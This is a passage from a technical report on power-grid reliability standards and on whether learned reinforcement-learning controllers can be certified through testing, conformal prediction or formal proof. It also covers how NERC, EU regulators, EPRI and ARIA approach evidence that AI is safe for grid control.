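Some supply-reliability rules limit the expected number of hours per year in which supply falls short of demand. Great Britain, for example, has used a standard of three hours a year. Such a limit has the same form as an undiscounted CMDP cost budget.

Most North American planners aim for at most one day of supply shortage in ten years. They usually take this to mean 0.1 days a year with any shortage, but some have read it as 24 hours of shortage in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year. If a typical shortage lasts four hours, the first reading allows only 0.4 hours a year, which is six times stricter.

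Like a cost budget, LOLE doesn't show how shortages are spread over time or how large they are. A grid with 30 hours of shortage once in ten years has the same LOLE as one with three hours every year, and a shortage of 50 MW counts as much as one of 5,000 MW. EU Regulation 2019/943 therefore requires countries with capacity mechanisms (payments to power stations for being available) to state their reliability standard as both LOLE and expected energy not served. The second measure also reflects the size of each shortage.

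The regulation bases the standard on what customers would pay to avoid a shortage and what new capacity costs. Suppose a megawatt of new capacity costs €60,000 a year, and customers lose €20,000 for every megawatt-hour they do not receive. If fuel costs are negligible, the extra megawatt is worth building as long as shortages last more than

$$\frac{€60{,}000}{€20{,}000 \text{ per hour}} = 3 \text{ hours a year}$$

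A Lagrangian method starts with a budget for violations and searches for the penalty weight that achieves it. A capacity planner does the reverse, calculating the budget from a price for each violation.

A LOLE standard sets, years in advance, how much capacity a country should have. Despite the shared form, it does not allow an operator three hours of violations. An operator who cut off customers to save money while spare capacity was available could not justify this by pointing out that LOLE was below three hours. In a real shortage, operators may have to disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the grid within its limits, and the rules on line flows still apply.

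A dispatch controller allowed three hours of unmet demand a year would have an incentive to leave some demand unmet whenever meeting it was expensive, until it had used up the allowance.

### Which guarantee fits which rule

The table matches each rule to the kind of constraint that a controller would need.

| Rule | What it limits | Matching constraint |
|---|---|---|
| IROL time limit (TOP-001) | Longest unbroken exceedance | Every-step limit on a timer |
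| N-1 criterion (EU regulation) | Flows after each listed failure | Every-step limit for all disturbances in a set |
| Recovery (BAL-002) | Imbalance 15 minutes after a loss | Deadline for all losses in a set |
| CPS1 (BAL-001) | Average over the past 12 months | Budget for the year that actually happens |
| Frequency minutes (EU regulation) | Total over a calendar year | Budget for the year that actually happens |
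| EN 50160 | Share of ten-minute values in each week | Budget for every week that actually happens |
| LOLE | Expected hours of shortage a year | CMDP cost budget |

The last row is the only exact match for a CMDP, and it does not apply to operation. The rules on averages are similar but apply to recorded values, so keeping the expected value within budget does not ensure that each week complies. For example, a voltage controller might average 40 bad values a week at one customer's connection. If low voltages occur mainly in cold weather, the connection might have no bad values in most weeks and 200 in one week out of five, which would break EN 50160 in about ten weeks a year.

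The remaining-budget method of Sootla and colleagues fits a weekly rule better, because it aims to keep the total within budget in every run. A yearly average such as CPS1 is easier, because good and bad periods are more likely to cancel out over half a million minutes.

Constrained RL could therefore be suitable for routine balancing, where a yearly average is part of the rule, but something else would still need to enforce the 30-minute limit. For line flows, a cost budget is suitable only if it is zero, or if the cost counts breaches of the timer and the budget keeps their probability low enough for the operator to accept.

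### How operators show compliance

Before operation, the evidence consists mainly of studies. TPL-001-5.1 requires planners to simulate at least peak and off-peak conditions and to vary assumptions such as demand. They must document those assumptions and explain why they chose the failures they studied. Another engineer can check such a study, but it covers only selected cases, so a grid that passes at peak and off-peak demand could still fail at a level in between.

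During operation, North American transmission operators must ensure the grid is assessed at least once every 30 minutes. EU operators must run a contingency analysis every 15 minutes. This analysis partly resembles a certifiable guarantee, because it checks every failure on a list and a third party could repeat the calculation. But each run covers only one set of measurements and one forecast. A controller that acts every five minutes could act three times between EU checks and six times between North American ones, so it would need a faster check of its own.

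Operators use records to show afterwards that they complied. For an interconnection reliability operating limit (IROL), NERC accepts computer logs that show when each exceedance began and how long it lasted. If the limit was never exceeded, the operator may sign a statement saying so. The operator of each balancing area keeps its balancing data for the current year and the previous three. NERC and its regional bodies check compliance through audits, spot checks and investigations, and operators also report their own violations.

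The consequences of a violation depend partly on its severity. Under BAL-001-2, exceeding the BAAL for 31 to 45 minutes is in the lowest severity class, and exceeding it for more than 75 minutes is in the highest. NERC sets a base penalty under its sanction guidelines and then adjusts it (NERC, 2012).

Records can show only that an operator complied in the past, so evidence that a new controller will comply would have to come from studies, tests or proofs.

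### Rules for automatic protection schemes

Power grids already use remedial action schemes, which detect particular conditions and automatically take drastic action, such as disconnecting a generator when the failure of one line would overload another. The rules for these schemes are the closest precedent for a learned controller, although the schemes act rarely and follow fixed logic, while a dispatch controller acts continuously.

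For years, North America lacked enforceable rules for reviewing remedial action schemes. Henneberg and Erwin explain in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* that FERC had ruled the original standards unenforceable, partly because they left blanks for regional bodies to fill in. FERC approved the current standard, PRC-012-2, in 2017, and NERC's *Implementation Plan for PRC-012-2* gave the industry three years to prepare.

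NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) sets out the process:

1. Before a scheme enters service, its owner sends the reliability coordinator a description of its logic and the studies behind it.
2. The coordinator reviews the scheme within four months, unless the two agree on another schedule. The owner must resolve any reliability problem before the coordinator approves it.
3. Planners evaluate the scheme at least every five years, including how it interacts with other automatic equipment.
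4. The owner tests it at least every six years, or every 12 years if a malfunction could not cause a serious disturbance.
5. If the scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, the owner helps to analyse what happened within 120 days. It has six months to submit a plan for correcting any deficiency.

The most demanding part requires planners to consider what would happen if any single component failed in a scheme that could cause a serious disturbance. If the failure makes the scheme act when it should not, the grid must remain stable and within its limits. If the failure occurs when an event requires the scheme to act, the grid must still meet the performance requirements for that event.

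To apply the first test to a learned controller, designers would assume that it takes a wrong action and check whether the grid survives. They could do this without understanding the neural network, by simulating every action the controller can take. This is feasible for any one state of the grid when there are 50 switching actions, as in the RL2Grid test, but covering every state is much harder. It is also unclear whether a bad decision by a correctly functioning network would count as a component malfunction, since the standard is meant for broken equipment.

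Updating a learned controller would also be difficult. A change to a scheme's logic, other than the correction of an existing error, requires a new review, and retraining would probably count as such a change if regulators applied this rule to learned controllers. An operator who retrained a controller every month could not wait four months for each approval, and a controller that kept learning in service would never have a fixed version to review.

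European rules, which are shorter, require operators to consider the consequences of a protection scheme malfunctioning and to verify that the scheme is about as reliable as ordinary protection equipment.

For one task, though, the text on EUR-Lex prescribes the type of controller. The automatic device that restores frequency in continental Europe and the Nordic countries must have "proportional-integral behaviour", meaning it responds to both the present error and the accumulated past error. It must also prevent the accumulated part from causing overshoot. A neural network that responded differently would not comply, regardless of its performance or what its designers had proved about it. An operator could still use RL to tune a controller of the prescribed type.

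### Probabilistic criteria and the case for N-1

The N-1 criterion treats all listed failures alike, regardless of how likely they are or how much it costs to guard against them. A probabilistic criterion would compare that cost with the expected damage.

Suppose a line fails on average once in five years, or about a 1 in 44,000 chance in any given hour. A failure would leave customers without 400 MWh, at a cost of €8 million, so the expected damage is about €180 an hour. If guarding against the failure, as the N-1 criterion requires, means redispatching power stations at €20,000 an hour, the precaution costs about 110 times as much as it saves. In a severe storm that makes the failure 200 times as likely, the expected damage rises to about €37,000 an hour, and the redispatch is worth paying for. The storm might also bring down two lines at once, which a basic N-1 check does not guard against.

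The answer can change if the failure could start a national blackout. If a blackout would cost €6 billion, redispatch is worthwhile even in good weather once the failure has more than about a 15% chance of causing one. Planners rarely know this chance with much confidence, because large cascades are rare and tend to follow different paths.

Operators have good reason to keep N-1. They can apply it without estimating the probability of each failure or the cost of a blackout, and the result for each failure is a pass or a fail. Neighbouring operators can also agree on a list of failures to test more easily than on a probability model, which matters because a failure on one operator's grid can spread to another's. The *European Union Electricity Market Glossary* calls N-1 a long-established and proven standard that transmission operators share.

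N-1 has not prevented every major failure. The Czech and Spanish grids both met the criterion shortly before their blackouts, according to operators' calculations. A probabilistic criterion would have helped only if its model had given a realistic probability to generators tripping one after another. Operators did not know how some Spanish relays were set, so they would probably have underestimated that probability.

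European rules for reserves already combine the two approaches. Each control block (usually one country) must hold enough of the reserve that restores frequency after an imbalance to cover its largest single loss. Together with slower replacement reserve, this reserve must also cover the block's imbalances at least 99% of the time, based on at least a year of records. Continental operators must hold enough of the faster reserve that first stops a fall in frequency to cover a loss of 3,000 MW. They may add a probabilistic calculation that aims to limit shortages of this reserve to no more than one in 20 years. In both cases, the probabilistic requirement can only add to the reserve needed to cover the specified loss.

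## Could testing take the place of proof?

Testing can support modest claims about how often a controller fails, but it is a poor substitute for proof when the important failures are very rare. To be 95% confident that a controller fails at most once in 10,000 years, an operator would need about 30,000 years of operation without a failure. A fast simulator can run that many years in under three hours, but the result applies to the real grid only if the simulation matches how often rare events occur and how severe they are.

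### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a controller fails in each monthly episode with probability $p$, and episodes are independent. Its chance of completing $n$ episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, the test must be long enough that a controller with a rate of $p$ would pass at most 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

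Supporting a claim that a controller fails in at most one of 1,000 monthly episodes takes 2,995 episodes without a failure, or about 250 years on a live grid. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, cites a stricter standard from nuclear power, where a system must often have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year. Testing to that standard would take 29,956 years without a dangerous failure.

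An operator could collect 30,000 years of operating data in one year by running identical controllers in 30,000 household microgrids. But the microgrids would all have much the same weather, so if that year had no severe heatwave, none of the data would show how the controller performs in one.

*Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn* (2026) explicitly separates the two probabilities in the claim. The inner one is the chance that the controller fails in a new run. The outer one, the confidence, is the chance that the test runs lead to a correct bound on that chance of failure. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only increases the number of episodes required from 2,995 to 6,905, whereas a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many episodes.

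The test also rejects many good controllers. A controller with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 episodes without a failure.

### After a failure or retraining

A tester can still support a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 after seeing a failure, but needs about 4,740 episodes in total with one failure and about 6,290 with two. The tester also has to fix the number of episodes in advance. Someone who plans 2,995 episodes but extends the test to 4,742 after seeing one failure gives the controller a second chance to pass. Under this procedure, a controller with a true failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

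A retrained policy is a new controller, so testing must start again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the fix can make the program.

Frequent retraining creates another problem if the operator installs the first policy that passes. Suppose 20 policies each fail once in 1,000 episodes and each gets its own test of 2,995 episodes. The chance that at least one of them passes is 64%. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) states that this kind of test requires scenarios that are independent of the controller, so episodes that the designers used to train or choose the policy do not count.

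### Classic results on very reliable software

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a tester can conclude from a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. If the tester has no other evidence, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

By their formula, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing. If it had failed once in the first 1,000 hours, the chance would be 25%. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. They also considered other evidence, such as the developer's past record, and concluded that it helps only a little.

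Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, where they examined whether testers could save time by extrapolating from how a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. The target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours. For one program, their model predicted that reaching this target would require removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but includes the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate reliability this high.

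Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that a tester can run much faster than real time. Suppose each test input takes 0.1 seconds and the system just meets their target. If it receives ten inputs a second in operation, testing would take 1.14 million years, on average, to show the first failure. If it receives one input a day, testing would take 1.32 years. They expected few real-time systems to qualify, but a grid controller that acts every half hour does.

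### Does simulation close the gap?

Pan and colleagues report that PowerZooJax runs 53,724 steps a second on its transmission task, using one graphics processor. At that speed, simulating 30,000 years in half-hour steps (about 526 million steps) would take 2.7 hours, and Butler and Finelli's target would take about 13 days. None of the controllers in the benchmark could pass, since each overloaded lines in at least 3% of steps, but computing time would not prevent a better one from passing.

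The main obstacle is that the test data cover only 90 days, so simulating 30,000 years would mean replaying each day about 120,000 times. Nothing else in the simulator is random, so a controller that makes no random choices would get the same result each time it replayed a day from the same starting point. The extra runs would add no evidence. Including the training data would extend the record to only one year.

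Designers could instead generate new days from a statistical model fitted to the records, but the result would then depend on the probability the model assigns to extremes. Suppose two models of daily peak demand have the same average and standard deviation, but one is a normal distribution and the other is a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. A peak five standard deviations above average is about 2,300 times as likely under the second model, though a year of records would probably contain no such day under either.

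Some events cannot happen in the simulator. The transmission task uses a simplified power flow calculation that leaves out voltage, so a cascade like Spain's could not occur in any of the 30,000 years. The controller also receives a perfect forecast of total demand for the next two hours.

Let $d$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real grid give to any event over a year. Then

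$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{simulated}} + d$$

A claim of one failure in 10,000 years requires $d$ to be below 0.0001, which a few years of records cannot establish. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a statistical bound on the gap between a simulator and the real system. The bound becomes tighter as samples cover the range of possible states more densely. On a grid, some of those states are close to collapse, and no operator would put the grid in them to collect data.

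Dalrymple argues that testing covers only a tiny fraction of possible scenarios, such as a transformer overheating in a heatwave just as clouds reduce solar output. But if the test episodes come from the same distribution as real operation, 2,995 clean episodes support the same claim about the failure rate however many scenarios exist. The example does show how the two distributions could differ, because a simulator that treats heat, cloud and equipment faults as unrelated would combine them too rarely. Testing can also give quantitative guarantees, which Dalrymple denies, but only for the distribution the tester used.

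### Searching for rare failures

Rare-event sampling concentrates simulations on dangerous conditions and then corrects for having done so. Liu, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events*, used a method called subset simulation to estimate how often a short circuit would make generators fall out of step on a nine-bus grid:

1. Simulate 1,000 random combinations of demand and wind.
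2. Keep the 100 that come closest to instability.
3. Generate 900 more combinations that are at least as close as those 100.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the combinations are unstable.

Three rounds narrowed the search to the most dangerous 0.1% of conditions, and on average about 49% of these were unstable. The estimated probability was therefore $0.1^3 \times 0.49 \approx 0.0005$, close to the estimate from 100,000 ordinary simulations. The method needed only about 3,700 simulations. When Liu and colleagues ran 100 batches of 3,700 ordinary simulations, 22 batches contained no failures.

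The result is an estimate, not an upper bound. The lowest of 100 repeated estimates was 0.000175, about a third of the benchmark figure. The method also needs a measure of how close each run came to failing, so it may miss a wrongly set relay that trips without near misses. And it assumes the tester knows the distributions of demand and wind, which is the same difficulty as before.

A related approach is to find the most probable path to failure, called an instanton, and sample around it. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) describes how this can make estimates of rare blackouts more efficient. If the tester makes storms 1,000 times as frequent as in reality, each failure in a storm counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimate will usually be too low if the search missed a second path to failure.

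Adversarial search ignores how likely each disturbance is and looks for any allowed one that makes the controller fail. Finding one disproves the claim that the controller is always safe. Finding none proves little unless the search has covered every case.

### Simulating every N-1 failure

Testing can cover every case on a list of single failures. On the 118-bus grid, 240 simulations can check the loss of each line and generator from a given state. The result needs no confidence level because every case on the list is checked. It amounts to a proof for that state, assuming the simulator is right. Repeating these checks at every half-hour step for 30,000 simulated years would take about 27 days if each check took as long as one PowerZooJax step, and would still cover only the states the simulation visited.

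### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past results to set a limit that the next one is unlikely to exceed, without assuming a particular probability distribution. The tester gives each run a score, such as its highest line loading, and sorts the scores. With 999 past scores, the chance that the next run's score will exceed all of them is at most one in 1,000. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses this method to certify a learned controller.

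This takes 999 runs instead of 2,995 because the claim is weaker. The one-in-1,000 figure is an average over all the sets of past runs the tester might have obtained, so it does not give 95% confidence that this particular controller fails at most once in 1,000 runs.

The method assumes that past and future runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their probabilities. A new controller can break this assumption by moving the grid into states it rarely visited before. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) tested the effect on N-1 checks. Operators often use a fast linear estimate to decide which failures they can skip in the full check. Manoharan used past data to set a threshold so that at most 15% of the skipped failures would overload a line. When the grids became more heavily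 loaded, the share rose to between 50% and 86% on two of the three test grids.

Manoharan runs the full calculation on a random sample of failures from the grid's current state. The sample reflects whatever the controller has just done, so the guarantee no longer depends on past data. The violation rate stayed within the budget on all three grids, with 29% to 75% fewer full calculations.

However, a 15% budget is very loose, because the N-1 criterion allows no violations. By the zero-failure formula, certifying a 15% limit takes 19 clean checks, and certifying a 1% limit takes 299. The 118-bus grid has only 186 lines, so checking every line would take fewer checks than certifying the 1% limit. Manoharan accepts that the method does not replace a full check where the rules require one.

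### Combining tests with proofs

Testing can support the claim that the probability of failure is at most $p$, at a given confidence and for a given distribution. This bound allows for some failures and gives no information about when they will happen. A proof over a bounded set of disturbances rules out every violation those disturbances could cause, however unlikely, but gives no probability for disturbances outside the set.

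Statistical tests can approve a larger set of operating states than proof can. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, compared the two approaches on simulated robots. The set of states that passed statistical tests was about six times as large as the mathematically certified set for a cart balancing a pole, and 224 times as large for a drone. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) finds that the number of samples its statistical method uses does not grow with the number of state variables, which would help on a large grid. But it notes that some states that break the constraints may remain.

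One way to combine proof and testing is to prove that a safety layer works and test everything else. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) does this for a learned controller. A theorem guarantees that, under the paper's model, safe actions exist whatever the policy proposes. Tests measure the cost of the policy's proposals and how often the system uses them.

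Tests can also check the assumptions behind a proof. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the probability that an assumption holds and treating every breach as a failure. For a bound on forecast errors, 2,995 days (about eight years) of records without a breach would support a claim of at most one breach in 1,000 days. The designers must choose the bound before looking at those records. Because the records test the forecasts, retraining the policy does not restart the count as long as the policy has no effect on forecast errors.

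If the proof covers every disturbance in a set $W$ and its model is right, failures can come only from outside $W$:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{outside } W) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{outside } W)$$

If disturbances outside $W$ occur at most once in ten years and the controller fails in at most one in 1,000 of them, it fails at most about once in 10,000 years. Supporting the first figure requires 29 years of records without such a disturbance, and supporting the second requires 2,995 simulations of disturbances outside $W$ without a failure. Together they give at least 90% confidence in the combined rate, with far less testing than 30,000 years of operation without a failure. But the simulations must represent those disturbances correctly, and 29 years of records without one would contain no example to base them on.

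## Do operators and regulators ask for certified guarantees?

In their main documents on AI, grid operators, their industry bodies and the EU ask for human control, explanations, good data, and records of testing and monitoring, but not for formal proof that a learned controller is safe. Researchers do ask for that proof, and their argument is strong for a controller that acts on a transmission grid by itself but weak for a tool that only advises an operator.

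### What researchers say about operators

Eichelbeck and colleagues wrote that power system safety should be certifiable, which is a judgment about what operators ought to want. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project aims to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries across Great Britain using multi-agent RL, because a central optimiser cannot handle millions of devices. Its researchers state that a lack of safety guarantees "has prevented industrial adoption" of such methods by system operators and aggregators, the companies that pool small devices and sell their combined flexibility.

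They do not name an operator or aggregator that rejected a method for this reason. They are also developing the guarantees they say are missing, so operators' own writing is better evidence.

### What operators have written

NERC comes closest to demanding a guarantee, because its November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations treats adverse events in those operations as intolerable. But NERC's remedy is to give the human operator the final say, which doesn't guarantee zero violations because the operator can miss a bad proposal.

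CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, completed a technical brochure on AI in grid operation in 2024. According to the summary in CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, its working group surveyed 109 participants from 26 countries, 58 of them system operators. The group then chose five uses to study in detail, based on maturity and industry interest. Only one, relieving congested lines, resembles the control tasks in benchmarks such as RL2Grid. The others include forecasting renewable output and managing alarms. The summary does not mention formal proof, but it warns that with less human oversight, people may understand less about how AI-driven decisions affect operations.

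ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of interpreting and explaining models. ERCOT, which manages 90% of the electric load in Texas, wants tools that show which inputs led to a result, or how a different input would have changed it. It says better data should be its top priority. Its list of barriers includes cost, staff training and security standards that restrict cloud computing, but not a lack of formal proof.

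An explanation lets an engineer judge whether a controller's reason for a proposed action makes sense, such as opening a line because a neighbouring line is at 97% of its rating, but it doesn't limit what the controller will do an hour later. A safety proof does limit later actions, though it may not help the engineer understand why the controller prefers one safe action to another.

During a windstorm in 2022, PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, had to deal with 16 transmission outages and ten contingencies. It ordered a utility to cut off some customers in advance because of the risk of cascading outages. PJM's tools suit problems with one contingency and one constraint. A later research paper proposed a method that calculates how much load to cut to relieve several constraints together, and uses machine learning to suggest which feeders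 to disconnect. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, report that the method passed its tests, but that PJM would still want an operator to verify each plan before issuing it.

PJM's abandoned projects also show what can stop an operator from using AI. PJM had a promising model for forecasting power exchanges with neighbouring grids, but no dedicated staff to maintain it. Another tool flagged unusual market bids, but PJM could not act on the results. A program for reading outage tickets required too much work to prepare the text. Walter and colleagues do not report that any project ended for lack of a safety guarantee.

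These were forecasting and analysis tools, so their history doesn't show what would stop PJM from adopting an automatic controller. Operators have mostly considered AI for less demanding roles. *Knowledge sharing brief AI in power systems* (2024), from ISON, a network of system operators, also discusses AI as automated decision support. The Oxford researchers could still be right that missing guarantees have held back learned control, but the operators' own papers don't confirm it.

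### EPRI's evidence packages

In August 2026, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, launched an initiative to help utilities assess AI before they use it. T&D World, a trade magazine, reports that more than 25 organisations joined as founding members, including NERC, PJM and the grid operator MISO. Their participation makes the initiative the best available sign of what evidence the North American industry may come to expect.

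EPRI's *SAFERai.power* describes a risk file for each important use of AI. The file would cover the system's purpose, data, limitations, test results, human oversight and incidents, along with the changes that would trigger a new assessment. EPRI also plans protocols for testing, monitoring, and falling back to a safe mode.

The developer and the utility would supply separate evidence, because a product that is suitable in principle can still be unsafe in a particular control room. For example, a developer might test a line-switching program that only proposes actions. A utility that let the program operate circuit breakers would need new evidence, even if the neural network was unchanged.

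EPRI distinguishes four degrees of autonomy: advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use. The required safeguards become stronger as the possible consequences grow and as the system gains more power to make changes.

The first full version of the framework is due 13 to 18 months into the programme, and the complete toolkit is due in 2028. EPRI plans to include templates for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. EPRI does not require a formal proof, but a utility could include one in a safety case.

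### What the EU AI Act requires

Neither the grid reliability rules nor the more general EU AI Act requires a formal proof. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management or operation of electricity supply, because a failure could endanger lives and disrupt society and the economy, according to the European Commission's guidance page *Critical Infrastructure*.

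National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* locates the duties for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 27. These are the most relevant to a grid controller:

- **Risk management (Article 9).** The provider, usually the developer, must reduce foreseeable risks until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** People must be able to understand the system's limitations, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
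- **Accuracy and robustness (Article 15).** Both must be at an appropriate level throughout the system's life. Backup or fail-safe plans can contribute to robustness.

The reference to probabilistic thresholds suggests that lawmakers expected providers to show a low enough failure rate, not to prove that failure is impossible. A constrained RL controller could in principle comply if its provider justified the threshold and the tests. A proof could strengthen the provider's case, but the provider would still have to meet the duties on oversight and documentation.

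High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* lists this assessment alongside technical documentation. Under Article 43, providers of systems for critical infrastructure carry out the assessment themselves, without an outside body. A certifiable guarantee is stricter in this respect because a third party must be able to check it.

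Providers do not yet have detailed standards for accuracy or robustness under the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a system meets the corresponding requirements if it conforms to an official harmonised standard. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one such standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Future standards could in theory call for formal methods in some applications, though the Act does not require them to.

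The duties for safety components in electricity supply apply from 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already in service by then comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. If retraining counts as a significant design change, it would bring a learned controller already in service under the duties. An operator might see retraining on new weather data as routine maintenance, yet the new policy could behave quite differently in a rare emergency.

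### Which grid systems count as high-risk?

On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk. Legal 500 reported on 20 November that the Commission had not yet adopted a final version. Even the final version will not be binding; *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

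*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the route into the high-risk category as narrow, because a system must meet several conditions at once, including being a safety component. In the Commission's electricity examples, classification mostly depends on whether a system has a direct safety function.

| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
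| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Forecasts demand to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Warns the control room of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and a person decides what to do |
| Detects anomalies for an operator to check | No | It only adds information for the operator |
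| Forecasts imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to potential harm |

The two anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart, since both give an operator information about unusual grid data. The operator's involvement cannot be the whole difference between them, because Legal 500 reports that under the draft, a system can be high-risk even if a person takes part in the decision.

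None of the electricity examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is an AI system that controls the grid itself. In the road traffic examples, the Commission treats a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that analyses traffic without directly triggering any change. By the same reasoning, a learned controller that opens circuit breakers to relieve overloads would probably be high-risk, and a program that only studies grid congestion would probably not be. The draft calls its examples non-exhaustive, so the final version could address grid control directly.

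A learned policy behind a separate safety layer is harder to classify. The Commission excludes the demand forecaster because other systems handle the core safety functions. A provider might argue that a policy that only chooses the cheapest action the safety layer allows should be excluded too. If regulators accepted this, adding a certified layer built with conventional software could take the learned part out of the high-risk category. That would give providers an incentive to use such layers even though the Act doesn't require them.

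The Commission leaves the imbalance forecaster out of the high-risk category, although it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and lead to supply problems. This is a problem for safety proofs because a safety layer may rely on such a forecast to calculate its safe set. If the forecast is wrong by more than the proof allows, the guarantee no longer holds.

### The case for proof

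Dalrymple, who then led a British government-funded research programme on mathematical guarantees for AI, made the case for proof in June 2025. The process has four steps:

1. Domain experts, with help from AI, turn safety requirements into equations. An example is a rule that voltage must never fall below a certain level.
2. An AI system develops a controller for a specific grid, together with a proof that it stays within these limits under all conditions covered by the model.
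3. A separate program checks the proof, and the operator uses the controller only if the proof passes.
4. While the controller runs, the operator monitors whether real conditions still match the model.

An operator would have to trust only the checking program and the model of the grid, not the AI system that wrote the proof. The checker can be much simpler than the AI system, so engineers have a better chance of examining it thoroughly. But the checker cannot verify that the grid model is accurate.

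Dalrymple also objects to fixing controllers one failure at a time. If tests show that a controller wrongly shuts down a power station when demand is high, engineers might add a rule against shutdowns at such times, which could then block a necessary emergency shutdown. With a formal specification, designers would have to state both requirements, and the proof would fail if no controller could satisfy them together. But the proof would not reveal the conflict if the designers forgot to include emergency shutdowns in the specification.

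The case for certified guarantees is partly economic. Operators keep large safety margins because they do not know exactly how close the grid is to a blackout. Dalrymple notes that Great Britain's operator spends over £3 billion a year on balancing and that some renewable energy goes to waste while conventional stations stay on as backup. AI might reduce those costs if operators could trust it. But in Eichelbeck and colleagues' microgrid test, the full safety layer raised daily costs by about 7% compared with a penalised controller, so AI would have to save more than that to justify the layer.

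Dalrymple writes that "probably safe" is not good enough for a grid, but his benchmark from nuclear power, a chance of dangerous failure below one in 10,000 per year, also allows a small probability of failure. His disagreement with supporters of constrained RL is therefore more about how small the risk must be, and what evidence would show that a system meets that limit, than about whether any risk is acceptable.

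### The programme's change of direction

Dalrymple's programme belongs to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and has £59 million in funding. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was to demonstrate AI with quantitative safety guarantees in real physical systems. In May 2026 ARIA published a new plan that concentrates on general tools for formal verification and on cybersecurity. It also cancelled a second funding call for applications in physical systems. Projects from the first call continue to their scheduled end, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser.

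ARIA attributes the change to unexpectedly fast progress in AI. It does not report that grid operators had lost interest, so the decision is not evidence against the need for guarantees. ARIA still names grid balancing as a possible demonstration, but because of the change, fewer new projects under this programme are likely to test provably safe AI on power grids.

ARIA wants fleets of AI agents to model and verify systems much faster than human teams can, and ultimately to allow safe use of AI in areas that now need constant human oversight. These tools could still help grid operators by making it easier to repeat a proof whenever a controller is retrained or the grid changes. They wouldn't supply the data operators lack on relays and small generators, which was a serious gap in Spain.

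### The argument for a certified layer

The argument for certifiable guarantees, put as a chain, runs as follows:

1. A single violation can start a cascade.
2. Constrained RL does not exclude violations.
3. Testing cannot rule out rare violations.
4. A learned controller therefore needs a certified safety layer.

The conclusion also assumes that nothing else on the grid would contain the violation and that a certified layer would prevent the violations that matter. The second assumption depends on whether the designers included the right limits and disturbances.

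The claim about cascades is true of some violations on transmission grids, as the Spanish and Czech blackouts show. A violation in a single household microgrid would normally affect only that household, but small devices can be dangerous if they share a policy. For instance, if a flaw made 150,000 electric cars start charging at 7 kW each at the same moment, demand would rise by 1,050 MW, which is more than the 1,000 MW of reserve that Great Britain held before its disruption in August 2019. The claim therefore applies to projects such as SAGEflex as well as to transmission control.

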